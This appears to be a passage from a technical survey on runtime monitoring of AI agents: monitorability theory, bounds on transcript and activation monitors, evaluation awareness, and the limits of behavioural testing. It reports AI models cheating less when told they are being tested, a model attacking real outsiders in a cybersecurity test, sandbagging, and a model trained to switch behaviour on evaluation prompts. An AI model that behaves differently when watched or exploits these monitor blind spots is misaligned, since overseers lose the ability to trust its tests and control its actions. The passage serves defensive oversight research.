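The proof extends any finite set of prefixes in two ways. The first extension is the set of all infinite runs, which satisfies the requirement because seriality lets us build a partner for each run one event at a time. The second violates the requirement. It pads the prefixes to equal length, adds to each the same event v, chosen so that F(v, v) is false, and continues them in every possible way. All the resulting runs have v at the same position, so none of them has a partner. Therefore, no finite observation can settle whether the requirement holds.

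If either condition fails, the requirement becomes monitorable. If F is reflexive, every run is its own partner and nothing can violate the requirement. If F is not serial, some event has no possible partner, and a single run that contains it proves a violation. The theorem covers one "for every" followed by one "there is", but Stucki and colleagues note that it extends easily to several of each, the form that generalized noninterference takes.

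The proof assumes that any run might still appear. A monitor may do better if it has information about which runs the system can produce. Stucki and colleagues illustrate this with data minimality, which requires that every input a program collects can affect its output. A program that takes two numbers and always returns the first violates this requirement. Watching it run can't prove the violation, because the next run might show that the second number matters. Someone who knows the program can rule out such a run. Stucki and colleagues built a monitor that uses a program analyser to do this and gives no verdict when the analysis is inconclusive. No comparable analyser exists for large language models, so operators have to rely mostly on statistics to check such requirements.

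### How much one transcript can reveal

Xu quantifies how easy a leak is to see in an assistant's reply. A reply that gives customer A an address belonging to customer B looks normal, but if the assistant tells A that "your delivery address is O+", anyone can see that the value comes from the wrong record.

Let P₀ be the probability distribution of transcripts from clean runs and P₁ the distribution of transcripts from leaking runs. Balanced accuracy, BA, is the average of two rates: how often a monitor approves clean transcripts and how often it blocks leaking ones. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ give to any one set of transcripts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For every monitor that reads a single transcript,

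BA ≤ ½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁).

To prove it, let A be the set of transcripts that the monitor approves. It approves clean transcripts with probability P₀(A) and blocks leaking ones with probability 1 − P₁(A), so

BA = ½[P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = ½ + ½[P₀(A) − P₁(A)].

The last bracket is at most TV by definition. A monitor reaches this bound if it approves exactly the transcripts that are more likely under P₀. A randomized monitor can't do better, because it is a mixture of deterministic monitors and its accuracy is their average.

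For example, suppose only three replies are possible, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in clean runs and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in leaking runs. The distance is 0.3, so no monitor can exceed 65%. A monitor that approves the first two replies and blocks the third reaches this limit, since it approves 80% of clean runs and blocks 50% of leaking runs, an average of 65%.

The inequality is a classical result, as Xu acknowledges. Xu uses it to separate what a monitor could not have known from what it failed to use. To do so, Xu built a test with a known distance and ran nine language models on it as monitors, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. (All of them are well behind the best models of late 2026.)

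Each of the 40 scenarios concerned one personal detail with four interchangeable values. Xu drew two values at random and used a simulated coin toss to assign one to the user and the other to somebody else. A clean reply stated the user's value and a leaking reply stated the other one. Because of the coin toss, both kinds of reply have the same distribution, so the total variation distance between them is 0 and no monitor can do better than 50%. To make leaks more visible, Xu took the leaked value from a different kind of field with probability λ, which makes the distance exactly λ.

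At λ = 0 every model scored about 50%, the best score possible. At λ = 1, where every leak was an obvious mismatch, a 20-line program that checked the value against a list scored 100%, while the models averaged 60.9% and the best model reached 70%. Xu then added an instruction to check whether the value was of the right kind for the field. Among the seven models tested both with and without the instruction, the average at λ = 1 rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, while the average at λ = 0 stayed at chance.

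Xu concludes that most of the shortfall did not come from a lack of capability, and found no link between a model's general ability and its score. Nine models are too few to rule out a moderate link, and stronger models may well make the check without the extra instruction. The 50% ceiling at λ = 0 is more durable because no improvement in the monitor can raise it.

### A second run and a rule for comparing

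Xu next varied what the monitor received at λ = 0. Some monitors saw one transcript. Others saw a second run of the same request with the other user's data changed, or the user's true value from storage. Half of them also received a rule, which for pairs of runs was to block if the stated values differed and approve if they matched. The average balanced accuracies were:

| Information | Without the rule | With the rule |
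|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| Two executed runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One transcript and the true value (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

In the top right cell, the monitors had to predict the second run before applying the rule. Their predicted values matched the real ones 1.2% of the time, far below the 25% expected from random guessing, mainly because they repeated the value they had just read. A sound monitor would return *inconclusive* in all of these undecidable cases, but when Xu let the monitors answer that they could not verify the session, they did so in only 12.6% of them.

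The pattern held for sycophancy, but the remedy was less reliable. A user gave an opinion on a factual claim, and the assistant either reported the truth or echoed the user. Xu kept only the cases in which the verdict agreed with the user, so that honest and sycophantic transcripts were identical. Monitors scored 49.6% on one transcript and 83.9% with an executed second run and the rule, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o did worse with the rule (89%) than without it (99%). An operator who has validated the method on leaks can't assume it works on sycophancy.

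Xu also reproduced a real bug that can make a production server send one user's cached data to another. The monitors stayed close to chance on single transcripts. With two runs and the rule, they scored 92.6% according to the main text, which describes changing the other user's data. The appendix gives 91.1% and describes comparing the faulty server with a repaired one.

The first version of Xu's test was faulty. Xu had written the pairs of values by hand, and the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. A monitor could therefore beat chance by picking that value, without detecting leaks. Checks by two leading language models had found no single transcript that revealed the answer. Correcting the flaw overturned three of Xu's findings. Test sets for activation probes can have the same flaw, which is harder to notice because nobody can spot such a shortcut by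 reading an activation.

### How many runs it takes when outputs are random

A monitor that blocks whenever two runs differ has a false alarm rate equal to the probability that two clean runs differ. For free text, this rate is close to 1 because two clean runs of a deployed model usually differ in wording.

The requirement therefore has to be that the probability distribution of replies is the same whatever the other user's data are. If the same replies are possible in both conditions, no finite number of runs strictly proves a violation, although evidence accumulates slowly. Xu shows that telling equal distributions from ones a distance ε apart, with a fixed chance of error, takes a number of runs per condition proportional to 1/ε², even when only two replies are possible.

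For R3, suppose the agent succeeds at half of its tasks. With 100 runs per condition, the standard error of the difference between the two success rates is about 7 percentage points, so a real drop of 5 points under test would be hard to distinguish from chance variation. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes about 5,000 runs per condition.

The number of runs needed also depends on what the monitor compares. When Xu's instruction was to compare only the stated value, a leak could go undetected only if all k runs contained the same foreign value. With four possible values, the probability of this is 4^(1−k). The formula predicts a balanced accuracy of 87.5% for two runs and 99.2% for four, and the monitors scored 88.4% and 99.3%.

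This narrow comparison can miss leaks elsewhere in the reply. Xu added a second detail to the replies, mentioned in passing, which could also leak. Monitors that compared only the main value caught 99.7% of the leaks in that value but 1.4% of the leaks in the second detail. Monitors that looked for any difference caught 90.4% of the leaks in the second detail, but they also flagged 75.7% of clean sessions.

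Another of Xu's theorems shows how quickly this gets worse. Suppose a reply contains 100 details, each with a one-in-ten chance of varying innocently between two runs, and a leak is equally likely to appear in any of them. If the variations are independent, even the best choice of details to compare gives a balanced accuracy of only about 52%. The operator can do better by comparing meanings instead of wording, which reduces innocent variation.

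R3 is at least clear about what to compare, because it covers only the quality of the agent's work. As a result, an agent can satisfy R3 by doing equally good work in both settings, even if it copies customer files only when it sees no sign of a test.

Xu notes that the experiments measured leakage and sycophancy, and that the findings extend to sandbagging and evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) only by analogy. The longer sessions were synthetic, and the experiments used no real agent framework. A system that recognizes the second run as a probe can also behave well during it, so a matching pair certifies only those two runs, not the system's general disposition. This is a serious weakness for R3, because the tester has to fake the condition "no sign of a test."

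### What activations add

Xu's monitors read only transcripts. If a monitor also reads activations, P₀ and P₁ become joint distributions over transcripts and activations, and the distance between them cannot shrink. It can grow when the log is incomplete. If B's file is in the model's context but missing from the log, the activations may show that the model copied the address from that file, and a monitor could then beat 50% on a leak that is not visible in the log. With a complete log and a single fixed model, the activations are a function of the text, so they add nothing to the distance.

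The distance can also grow when the compliant and violating runs come from different models. One model may fail a problem because it can't solve it, while another computes the answer and withholds it. Their activations could be quite different even if their transcripts are identical, which is the best argument for using activations to detect sandbagging.

A probe may be unable to use the whole difference. Xu shows that the same bound applies to any limited class of monitors, but with a smaller distance that counts only the sets those monitors can approve. A linear probe can approve only the activations on one side of a flat boundary, so its ceiling may be well below that of a less restricted monitor reading the same activations.

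Even a probe that separates the two groups perfectly has learned a correlate of the violation, because R3 concerns what the same agent does in another run. An operator who has the model's weights has everything that determines the other run's distribution, but for a large model the practical way to work it out is to do a second run on the other input.

### Would a probe for test awareness be enough?

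A natural reply is to train a probe to detect when the model believes it is being tested, and to distrust any test in which the probe fires. The probe would probably fire often, because models often recognize an evaluation and say so, as Hsu and Arnesen (2026) note in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*.

Even if the probe makes no errors, R3 depends on how the model acts on its belief that it is being evaluated, which varies. Hsu and Arnesen compared six models in safety tests and in similar production situations. All six did worse in the tests, whereas the usual fear is that models do better when tested. Telling an agent that it was under evaluation did not significantly change its success rate. Telling it what the test measured changed the rate a lot, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. A probe that detects only whether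 the model believes it is being evaluated would have missed what the model believes the test measures.

Other models do react to the bare statement. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models in an environment that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line about a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, covers one environment, and is presented as tentative. Still, a drop as large as Fable 5.2's is hard to dismiss, and finding it required comparing runs with and without the line.

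A related belief is whether the people an action would affect are real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed a cybersecurity test in which Claude Mythos 5 had tried to attack real outsiders. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in scenarios where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Its answers to these questions did not predict its actions.

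Anthropic examines its models' internals for evaluation awareness and its effect on behaviour. In its audits of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored how far the model's actions were shaped by internally treating the situation as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts received a score that connects this awareness to a concrete choice, against 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. This method comes closer to R3 than a probe for the belief alone. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed behaviour or in which direction, since the model may have become more or less careful.

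Activations can help researchers create the missing second run. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card on an experiment that suppressed a direction in activation space associated with being in a test. In the resulting run, the model's recognition of the test was weaker and misaligned behaviour rose moderately, while random directions had much smaller effects. The comparison is still imperfect, because suppressing one direction may leave other traces of the model's belief that it is being tested, and may disturb something else.

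The probe would be better used to filter test runs than to raise alarms. A tester could keep only the runs in which it doesn't fire and treat the model's behaviour in them as a sample of its behaviour in deployment. If the probe fired in nine out of ten runs, only 100 of 1,000 would remain. Those 100 might also be unusual in other ways, such as having short or dull tasks. The inference to deployment also fails if the model's behaviour depends on some feature of tests that it doesn't represent as "this is a test".

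### What finite tests can identify

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives a general argument that passing tests cannot establish a model's alignment. It treats alignment as a hidden hypothesis θ about how the model behaves in every possible interaction, and it makes three assumptions:

1. The evaluator observes behaviour only on a finite set of interactions.
2. A model's behaviour may depend on a signal correlated with the evaluation, such as the wording of a system prompt.
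3. Two different hypotheses, θ and θ′, lead to the same behaviour on every interaction in the test and to different behaviour elsewhere.

It follows that no test of this kind can distinguish θ from θ′, even if the evaluator repeats it. The probability of any test transcript is a product of the probabilities of the evaluator's messages and of the model's responses, averaged over the signal. All these factors are equal under θ and θ′, so every possible set of test results has the same probability under both hypotheses.

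The conclusion depends mostly on the third assumption, which implies it directly when combined with the first. The second assumption serves mainly to make the third believable. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as conditional, not as a universal impossibility. Its practical force depends on whether training produces models like θ′, which the theorem does not address.

Two constructions show that such models can exist. One uses simulated agents crossing a grid with deadly lava tiles. Every test layout had guardrails, but only half of the deployment layouts did. In testing, a robust agent failed in 0.009% of episodes, and an agent that took shortcuts when it saw few guardrails failed in 0.008%. In deployment, the robust agent failed in 0.024% of episodes and the shortcut-taking agent in 48.4%.

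Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B to output a refusal label when the system prompt announced an evaluation and a compliance label when it announced deployment. The model did so on every held-out request, but when the system prompts were paraphrased, it produced the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. It had learned to switch labels based on the prompts' wording, which makes it a weak model of a strategic deceiver. Still, an evaluator who always used the original evaluation prompt would never have discovered that it switched.

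The same paper also derives a more constructive result. Let R be the setting, test or deployment with equal probability, and let Z be everything the model can observe about it. If V is the total variation distance between the model's behaviour in the two settings, then

V ≤ √(2·I(Z; R)),

where I(Z; R) is the information that Z carries about R, in natural units. Suppose the only clue is a two-valued one that lets the model guess the setting correctly 55% of the time. It carries about 0.005 units, so the probability of any given behaviour can differ between the settings by at most 10 percentage points. If the model can recognize tests with certainty, the right-hand side exceeds 1 and the bound excludes nothing.

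This suggests making tests resemble deployment instead of trying to read the model's beliefs. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* uses a new model to replay anonymized conversations from a recent deployment, partly to reduce evaluation awareness. However, nobody can compute I(Z; R) for real text, where a clue may be anything from a date to a suspiciously tidy folder. Even if a classifier fails to tell tests from deployment, there may be clues it missed.

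The theorem concerns behavioural evidence. Santos-Grueiro mentions interpretability as a possible way past it, but notes that nobody has established which internal features correspond to robust alignment. Recording activations shrinks the set of hypotheses that fit the data, but not to one. For example, someone could add to a well-behaved network a single feed-forward unit whose output is exactly zero throughout the tests and large on some input outside them. Every vector in the residual stream would be the same in both networks during the tests, so any probe on those vectors would give the same scores. Telling the networks apart would require inspecting their weights or running them on an input that activates the added unit.

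## What a sound monitor over activations requires

Monitorability theory establishes whether a correct verdict can exist. Whether a particular program, such as an automaton over tool calls or a probe with a threshold, gives a correct verdict also depends on what the program observes and which runs the system can produce.

### Sound, complete and perfect monitors

Stucki and colleagues define a monitor's correctness in terms of an observation O and a set of runs S. O is the finite information the monitor has received so far, such as a prefix of a run, and S contains every run the system can produce. O permanently violates a requirement if every run in S that extends O violates it, and permanently satisfies the requirement if every such run satisfies it.

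A monitor is sound if it meets two conditions:

- It answers *violated* only if the observation permanently violates the requirement.
- It answers *satisfied* only if the observation permanently satisfies the requirement.

A monitor that always returns *inconclusive* trivially meets both conditions. A perfect monitor is sound and also returns a conclusive verdict whenever the observation permits one.

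A perfect monitor need not be complete. A complete monitor raises an alarm on every violation, which is sometimes impossible with the available observations. For example, R2 requires the agent to eventually answer every request. No prefix is enough to determine whether R2 is satisfied or violated, so a monitor that always outputs *inconclusive* is perfect for R2 even though it misses every violation.

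*Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now* (Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando, 2022) defines a useful standard weaker than perfection. A monitor is almost complete if, whenever a perfect monitor would already have given a verdict, some further observation would bring this monitor to the same verdict. The paper also proves that every requirement is contained in a tightest safety property, and that monitoring this property gives exactly the same *violated* verdicts as monitoring the requirement itself. For "the agent never leaks a record and eventually reports that its task is done", the tightest safety property is "the agent never leaks a record", so an operator who only wants alarms can monitor that alone.

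Building a perfect monitor can take a lot of computation or be impossible. If a formula contradicts itself, every run violates it, so a perfect monitor must reject it before the first event. A method for building perfect monitors could therefore be used to check whether a formula contradicts itself. The 2019 paper *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* concludes that building such monitors is at least as hard as this check, which is already PSPACE-complete for linear temporal logic (the worst cases are believed to take exponential time). Stucki and colleagues give a harder case. A deterministic program's code determines whether it halts or runs forever, so the verdict is fixed before the program starts, but no algorithm can work out that verdict for every program.

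### Two meanings of "sound"

In runtime verification, a sound monitor raises no false alarms. *NEST* (2026) uses the word this way in a theorem about network traffic monitors, which never classify a good message as bad if the protocol meets two technical conditions.

Static analysts, who examine a program's code without running it, often use "sound" in nearly the opposite sense. *In Defense of Soundiness* calls an analysis sound if its result covers all possible executions of the program. An error checker that is sound in this sense misses no errors, but it may report many that can never occur. Not all static analysts use the word this way. In *The soundness of bugs is what matters*, Godefroid (2005) urged researchers to look for "sound bugs", meaning bugs that can really happen.

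Smaragdakis, in *From Soundiness to Soundness*, traces both meanings of "sound" to one definition, that an analysis is sound if its claims are true. A bug detector is therefore sound if every bug it reports is real, while a verifier is sound if there are no bugs beyond those it reports, which makes a sound verifier a complete bug finder.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs leak a record. One monitor flags four of the leaking runs and nothing else. It is sound as a leak detector because every run it flags does leak, but six of the runs it doesn't flag leak too. Another monitor flags all ten leaking runs and 50 harmless ones. None of the runs it leaves unflagged leak, but most of its alarms are false. A developer who advertises either monitor as "sound" should say whether the word applies to the runs it flags or the runs it doesn't.

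### Black-box, gray-box and white-box monitoring

A verdict's correctness depends on S. Stucki and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- A black-box monitor treats every run as possible, so its verdicts are correct for any system.
- A gray-box monitor uses an approximate set of runs, for example from a model of the system.
- A white-box monitor uses the exact set.

Knowing more about the system lets a monitor reach conclusive verdicts more often, but those verdicts are guaranteed correct only if its approximation of the system includes every run that can happen. Including some runs that cannot happen may make a conclusive verdict inconclusive, but it cannot cause a false alarm, because if every run in the larger set violates the requirement, so does every real one. If the approximation omits runs that can happen, the monitor may answer *violated* when one of the omitted runs complies. Any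 collection of recorded runs carries this risk, including a probe's training set.

In machine learning, "white-box" usually means access to the model's weights. An engineer with the weights can compute any single run but can't list all the runs, because there are too many possible inputs. For verification, a large language model with public weights is therefore still at best a gray box.

Activations add observations to O but do not narrow S. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* defines a monitor as a function of the inputs and outputs so far, while an activation monitor also receives readings from inside the model. These extra readings can rule out more runs, but only if the monitor's designer knows which runs can produce which readings.

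### Verdicts as knowledge

Bollig expresses the same idea in terms of knowledge. An observer knows a fact if the fact holds in every run of the system that is compatible with the observations so far. A monitor may report *violated* only if an observer with the same observations would know that the run violates the requirement.

A program can have knowledge in this sense. Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, applies the idea to a ten-line program. Moses proves that if a fact is a necessary condition for an action, then knowing the fact is also a necessary condition for it. If a program acts without knowing the fact, there is another possible situation in which it has the same information but the fact is false. The program acts there too, so the fact wasn't a necessary condition after all. One of Moses's examples is a cash machine that may pay only customers with enough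 money. If it loses its connection to the bank, it has to turn away even a rich customer. For a monitor, the action is raising an alarm and the fact is the violation.

How much an observation reveals depends on which other runs could have produced it. In another of Moses's examples, four computers are connected in a line, each holding a number, and the first must print only the largest of the four. The first holds 75 and receives 100 from the second. If each computer passes on the larger of its own number and the one it received, the first can safely print 100. If the second sent only its own number, the third might hold 150, so the first must wait. Similarly, a probe score of 0.97 justifies a conclusive verdict only if someone has established how such scores arise.

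Moses says that a designer must supply the necessary information and make sure that the program detects it. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that activations almost surely identify the prompt, so activations are a very good source of information. The probe has to detect what is needed, and it does so by reducing thousands of activation values to one number.

The observations may also be faulty. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) examines which properties a monitor can still check reliably when events are lost, swapped, repeated or corrupted before reaching it. R1, the ban on sending customer records to outside addresses, tolerates some of these faults. Losing an event can hide a leak but can't create one, so alarms stay correct but the monitor may miss some leaks. Swapping two events doesn't change the verdict. The stricter rule that the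 agent sends nothing outside after opening a customer record is more fragile, because a swap can make an email sent before the record was opened appear to come after it. Corruption can produce false alarms under either rule. Compressing or rounding an activation before the probe reads it is a mild form of corruption.

### Diagnosability and opacity

The theory of diagnosis deals with faults that the observer cannot see directly. A system is diagnosable with delay D if, at most D steps after any fault, the observer can determine that a fault has occurred.

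Bollig illustrates this with four systems. At every step, the observer sees either a signal (p or r) or a blank. In each system, a run without a fault shows p forever.

| System | What a run with a fault shows | When the observer knows of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p up to and including the fault, p once more, then r forever | Two steps after it |
| 2 | p forever | Never |
| 3 | p, except for a blank at the fault | At once |
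| 4 | p up to and including the fault, p for any number of further steps, then r forever | Eventually, with no limit on the delay |

System 1 is diagnosable with a delay of 2, and System 3 with a delay of 0. (One passage in Bollig's notes says that immediate detection fails in all four systems, but a later example correctly gives System 3 a delay of 0.) System 4 eventually reveals every fault, but no fixed deadline holds for all its runs.

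A monitor that catches every fault within D steps and never raises a false alarm exists exactly when the system is diagnosable with delay D. Suppose one run contains a fault, another has had none, and their observations agree until D steps after the fault. No such monitor can exist for this system, because it would have to raise an alarm on the first run and stay silent on the second after receiving the same input in both. Diagnosability is therefore a requirement on pairs of runs, and a program can check it by self-composition. The time this takes grows polynomially with the number of states, so the check is practical for a controller with 500 states but not for a large language model, which has far too many states.

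Diagnosability also means that the absence of an alarm rules out all faults except those too recent to have been detected. If a monitor with delay 2 has raised no alarm by step 100, no fault occurred in the first 98 steps. Bollig proves that an observer can always detect faults with delay D if and only if it can always confirm their absence with the same delay.

At the opposite extreme, a system is opaque if the observer can never know that a secret event has occurred, because every run that contains the event looks like one that doesn't. Bollig's example has the same runs as System 2, with a secret in place of the fault. Security engineers want opacity when, for example, a log of public activity must not reveal that somebody has opened a confidential file.

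For a language model, suppose the fault is an unsafe internal state, such as one in which the agent is about to copy a customer's record into an outgoing email. The observation at each token is the probe's reading, where p means low and r means high. In System 1, the reading rises two tokens after the unsafe state and stays high. In System 3, it deviates at a single token, which a monitor that averages over the whole email could miss. In System 4, the high reading always comes, but possibly after the agent has sent the email. In System 2, the unsafe state never affects the reading, so a monitor is sound only if it never raises an alarm.

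Many systems are neither diagnosable nor opaque. In such a system, some violations may produce readings that no harmless run produces, while others produce the same readings as harmless runs. A sound monitor can catch only the first kind.

Adding another observer may help. In one of Bollig's examples, each fault sends a signal to only one of two observers. Neither can catch every fault alone, but an alarm from either is correct, and together they catch them all. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) demonstrates something similar with working software. One monitor checks that a workflow has a current approval. Another reads an outgoing report and blocks it if the destination is not on a list or if the text contains a particular secret-key marker. On scripted runs, the report monitor did not catch missing or outdated approvals, and the approval monitor could not detect the key in the text.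 Both apply their rules exactly, so more accuracy would not have helped. A probe and a monitor of tool calls might complement each other in the same way.

### The argument for activation monitors, premise by premise

An optimistic argument for sound and complete activation monitors runs as follows:

1. The model's internal state determines the probabilities of its next token.
2. The state therefore shows whether the run will violate the requirement.
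3. The requirement has a definition that doesn't depend on the probe.
4. Among the states the model can reach, the probe raises an alarm on those that lead to a violation and on no others.

If all four premises hold, no alarm is false and no violation escapes.

**The state determines the next token's probabilities.** This is true by construction, since the model computes them from the final vector at the last position. To generate later tokens, the model also uses vectors stored from earlier positions, so the relevant state includes all of these vectors. A simple probe reads one layer at one position, which is a small part of that state.

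The state doesn't necessarily show whether the run will violate the requirement, because the software draws tokens at random. The softmax function gives every token a probability above zero, at least in exact arithmetic. Suppose the agent is halfway through typing a customer's record into an email, and its state gives a probability of 99.9% to the next piece of the record. The agent could still stop and delete the draft, so the observation does not permanently violate R1. A strictly sound monitor must return *inconclusive* until the agent completes the call, and by then the text of the call also shows the leak.

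If an operator has the software always choose the most probable token, the model's state determines every token up to the next outside input, such as a tool result. A leak can then be certain before the agent has written it. But the general way to find those tokens is to run the model and read them. A probe that raises an alarm earlier approximates this with less computation, and its correctness needs a separate proof.

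For a requirement on outputs, then, reading activations can allow an earlier verdict, but it doesn't reveal any fact that the finished text would hide. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) treats the model as a dynamical system and proves a related result, that only one sequence of internal states is compatible with the text for an observer who sees the whole context. If the user cannot see a system prompt, several sequences can be compatible with the same output. The internal state may therefore be hidden from a user, but not from an operator who has the weights and the full log.

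The prompt can also be recovered from the activations. The algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues starts at the first position, tries tokens from the vocabulary until one produces matching activations, and then moves on to the next position. It needs the activations at every position, and they leave efficient recovery from the final vector alone to future work. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends their proof to the model's output probabilities, so in principle these also identify the prompt. A probe is still useful, because an early warning can matter a lot when a tool call is about to do damage.

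**The requirement is defined independently of the probe.** R1 meets this condition because a person can read an email and decide whether it contains a customer record. R4, which bans asserting what the agent internally represents as false, is harder because somebody has to define "represents as false".

If engineers define a lie as a probe score above 0.8, the probe is sound and complete by definition, even if its weights are random. That guarantee would not show that the probe detects lies, because nothing connects the score to what people mean by a lie.

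Robotics has the same problem. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) notes that the usual specification languages describe quantities such as position, speed and force, whereas robots that rely on cameras often work with learned vectors. It calls writing formal specifications over such vectors an open challenge. Engineers can at least measure a robot's position, but they have no instrument for measuring what a language model represents as false.

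As a substitute, researchers could instruct a model to lie and label its states accordingly. This gives a clear criterion for those runs, but a model that lies without instructions may be in a different kind of state. They could instead say that a model represents a claim as false if it denies the claim when asked in a neutral setting. This criterion is independent of the probe, but it makes R4 a requirement on pairs of runs, so checking R4 takes a second run. It also assumes that the model answers honestly in the neutral setting, which is part of what R4 is supposed to establish.

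**The probe raises an alarm on the right states.** The alarm region of a linear probe is the higher-scoring side of its flat boundary. The probe is sound only if every run that reaches this region violates the requirement, and complete only if every violating run enters the region at some point. Both conditions concern only reachable states, meaning those that some input can produce. The probe's average accuracy is irrelevant, because one reachable harmless state in the alarm region makes it unsound.

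A training set contains only a sample of the reachable states. If a monitor makes no errors on 10,000 labelled texts, engineers have checked both conditions on 10,000 states out of a practically unlimited number. Extending the result to the rest requires a proof about how the model computes its activations, which testing more samples cannot provide.

### Six states and one probe

A probe can fail even when the engineers know every reachable state. Suppose a model can end its reply in only six states, each an activation made up of two numbers. The probe adds the two numbers and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold.

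| State | Activation | Score | Did the run violate the requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | 1 | No |
| B | (1, 1) | 2 | No |
| C | (3, 0) | 3 | No |
| D | (1, 2) | 3 | Yes |
| E | (2, 3) | 5 | Yes |
| F | (4, 2) | 6 | Yes |

States C and D both have a score of 3. With any threshold below 3, the probe flags C, which is a false alarm, and with a threshold of 3 or more, it misses D. No threshold makes the probe both sound and complete.

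The best possible monitor that reads only the score gives three verdicts: *violated* above 3, *satisfied* below 3 and *inconclusive* at exactly 3. It is sound, but it raises no alarm on D.

The activations contain enough information to separate the two groups. The second number is at most 1 in every harmless state and at least 2 in every violating one, so a probe that reads only that number, with a threshold of 1.5, classifies every state correctly. The original probe could not separate the groups because it added the numbers together.

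A better choice of weights doesn't always exist. If we add a harmless state G at (2.5, 2), halfway between D and F, any linear probe that flags both D and F also flags G, because a linear probe's score at a midpoint is the average of its scores at the two ends. A monitor with a curved boundary could still separate the groups. As long as different texts produce different activations, some function of the activations will classify any finite set of finished replies correctly. But engineers have to find that function and prove that it is also correct on the replies they have not seen.

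Knowledge of the system can also make the original probe sufficient. Suppose G is absent and the company can prove that state C arises only from a type of attachment that its mail server always rejects. C is then unreachable, and a threshold of 2.5 makes the probe both sound and complete. If someone later changes the mail server's settings to accept these attachments, C becomes reachable again and the guarantee no longer holds, even though neither the probe nor the model has changed.

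### The requirements

To claim that an activation monitor is sound for every run, a developer needs five things:

1. **A specification.** It has to say what counts as a violation in terms that someone could apply without consulting the probe. For R1, this means rules for recognising a customer record and an outside address.

2. **A proved link from activations to the property.** For soundness, the theorem must state that every run which reaches the alarm region violates the requirement. Completeness needs the converse, that every violating run enters the region. *Prophecy* (2025), a tool that extracts explicit rules from a network's activations and checks them while the network runs, shows what the statement of such a link might look like. Because the tool learns the rules from labelled data, each rule still needs a proof. A certified classifier head, a final component with proved behaviour,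 covers only the step from activation to alarm.

3. **A model of the reachable states that leaves none out.** Including unreachable states is safe but makes the monitor less decisive. Static analysts have long faced the same difficulty. According to Smaragdakis, no practical analysis of whole programs is sound for a full modern language, and the published proofs apply to simplified ones. One of the proposed remedies is an analysis that reports only what it can guarantee, which yields results for about 40% of the variables in realistic programs. The counterpart for a language model would be a monitor that gives conclusive verdicts on a few tightly restricted kinds of input and answers *inconclusive* on everything else.

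4. **Fixed weights and arithmetic.** A proof about activations concerns one particular function. Retraining the model changes that function, and so can hardware that rounds differently. The proof also has to cover the rounded numbers that the computer uses, since a theorem about exact real numbers may fail for them.

5. **A verdict in time.** If the agent writes the last token of a tool call 20 tokens after it enters the unsafe state, and the software executes the call immediately, a monitor with a delay of 25 tokens is too late. The operator needs a proved limit on the delay, or software that holds each call until the monitor has finished.

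## Monitors in which one part is proved correct

Developers who cannot meet all five requirements can still prove exactly how one part of an activation monitor behaves and test the rest. Researchers have done this for a record of the activations that training data produce, for the last layer of a classifier, and for logical rules that turn detected concepts into alarms. The value of each proof depends on the parts of the monitor it does not cover.

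### Recording the activations seen in training

The oldest of these designs comes from image recognition, where networks often classify inputs with high confidence even when the inputs are unlike anything in their training data. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) gave 10,000 pictures of clothes to networks trained to recognize handwritten digits. The networks classified about 4,000 of the pictures as some digit with a probability above 0.95.

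*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) proposed checking a late layer of the network instead of its confidence. The layer replaces negative numbers with zero, so each neuron (one number in the layer) is either off (zero) or on (positive). Three neurons with values (0, 0, 1.7) have the pattern 001. After training, engineers run the training images through the network again and store, for each class, the patterns of all images that it classified correctly. They then add every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most γ positions. With γ = 1, the pattern 001 adds 101, 011 and 000. In operation, the monitor warns when an image's pattern is not in the set for the class the network assigned to it.

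A warning therefore proves that no correctly classified training image of that class had a pattern within γ positions of the new one. This holds for every possible input. It does not prove that the network has made a mistake, as the results on handwritten digits show. The network misclassified 1.19% of the validation images, and the last column follows from that figure and the two before it:

| γ | Images flagged | Flagged images that the network got wrong | Share of all errors flagged |
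|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | about 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | about 37% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | about 16% |

A larger γ makes each warning more informative but leaves more errors undetected. On German traffic signs, a monitor for stop signs with γ = 3 did better, but 45% of its warnings were still about correct answers.

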